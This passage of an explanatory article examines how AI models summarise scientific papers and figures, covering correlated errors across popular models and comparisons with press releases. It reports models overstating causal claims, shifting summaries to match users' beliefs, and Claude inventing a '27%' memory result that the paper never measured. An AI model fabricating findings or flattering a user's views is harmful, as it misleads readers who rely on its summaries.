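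A model generated the questions, and if it worked mainly from the captions, the test would have favoured caption search. But the questions didn't repeat the captions word for word, and a simple search for matching words also found only 4 of the 100 figures. Kumar and colleagues add that a scientific figure often makes no sense without the conditions stated in its caption. The gap is wide enough to give tool builders good reason to index figures by caption.

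The tool then finds a figure by what its authors wrote about it. If their caption doesn't mention a sudden drop in one curve, a question about such a drop may not lead to that figure. Captions can also be wrong. Silicon Canals noticed that a figure caption in Isch and colleagues' own paper says the request for caution reduced causal claims across the models, while the main text makes an exception for GPT-4.1. A tool that read only the caption would omit the exception.

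After finding the figure, the tool may pass the image to a multimodal model, or only the caption. Readers usually can't tell which from the answer. A precise value doesn't prove that the model received the image, since models have confidently named labels too blurred to read. A reader can partly check by asking for a value that appears only in the figure and comparing the answer with the plot, but that requires opening the paper.

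### The same error in many places

Peters and Chin-Yee warn that AI summaries could cause large-scale misinterpretation of research. Part of the concern is that many people use the same few models. If one newspaper misreports a study, readers of other newspapers may still understand it correctly, but a popular model's error might reach everyone who asks it about the study.

Suppose 1,000 people ask about the same figure, and each has a 5% chance of a wrong answer. On average, 50 of them will be misled, whether or not the errors are related. What changes is how the errors are distributed. If N people each have an error probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the variance of the number misled is

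N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

If errors are independent (ρ = 0), the standard deviation of the number of readers misled is about 7, so that number will nearly always lie between 30 and 70. If ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 69. If everyone gets exactly the same answer (ρ = 1), there is a 95% chance that nobody is misled and a 5% chance that all 1,000 readers are, and they couldn't detect the error by comparing answers with a colleague who used the same model.

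The chatbot market is concentrated. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, about a quarter used Gemini, and other chatbots had fewer users. There is also good evidence that different models share some tendencies. Isch and colleagues tested five models from three companies, and all five overstated causes when the prompt asked for plain language. Charts can have a similar effect. In Mahbub and colleagues' tests, inverted axes changed the answers of all ten models.

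Models may also be making papers more alike. *SciZoom* (2026) compares machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The phrase "existing methods often" appeared about ten times as often, although the later collection was only 1.7 times as large. The researchers think AI-assisted writing is a likely cause but don't extend the result to other fields. If they are right, a model that summarises such an abstract starts from text that is already less cautious.

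Models that share a tendency can still make different errors. Given the same abstracts and asked equally for accuracy, Llama 3.3 widened the claims in about nine times as many abstracts as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. A single model can also vary between runs, as TinyChart did in Berkane and colleagues' test. The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* also reports that models can shift their summaries of the same paper to suit the user's beliefs. Errors would then differ between people, though people who already agree with one another might get the same one.

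On this evidence, widely used models probably push many readers in the same direction, towards broader and more causal claims. None of these studies tested whether the models also spread the same wrong number. That would require asking several models about the same figures many times, through many accounts, and counting how often the errors matched.

### How people do the same job

Journalists and press officers were overstating research long before chatbots were available. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the papers behind them and the resulting news. It found exaggerated advice in 40% of the releases and exaggerated causal claims in 33%. Of the releases about animal research, 36% overstated what it meant for people.

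When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the related news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. This was an observational study, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. But it suggests that one source could spread the same overstatement to many readers even without AI.

Researchers overstate their own results too. Isch and colleagues used language models to classify 194,631 cross-sectional papers and found causal wording in the titles or abstracts of 46%. The yearly share rose from about 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024. A faithful summary would repeat those claims, so a model that follows a request for caution could describe the findings more carefully than the abstract does.

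Whether AI does better or worse than people depends on who it is compared with. The *Journal Watch* experts' summaries did not contain detectably more broad statements than the original articles, and the models that Peters and Chin-Yee compared with them did much worse. Compared with the graduates in Isch and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 did worse without a warning and better with one. Sumner and colleagues' press officers fall somewhere between experts and untrained readers, but their results can't be compared directly because that study defined exaggeration differently.

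Experts can also cover only a small fraction of papers. Eisenstadt's team writes three to six summaries a week. According to Kumar and colleagues, arXiv alone received about 284,000 new papers in 2025, or roughly 5,500 a week. Experts will never summarize most of these, so a reader without AI would either have to rely on the abstract or never hear of the paper.

For those readers, an imperfect summary may well be better than nothing, and a single misleading one may do limited harm. In Isch and colleagues' experiment, reading an abstract changed people's beliefs about the subject only slightly, compared with people who hadn't read one. The risk is greater when someone repeats a specific finding. In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper about using poetry workshops to discuss environmental change, and Claude replied that the study had proved that poetry improves memory by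 27%. The study didn't measure memory and contains no such figure. Illingworth recognised the error, having co-written the paper. Another reader could have found it in a couple of minutes by opening the paper, but would have had no particular reason to look.
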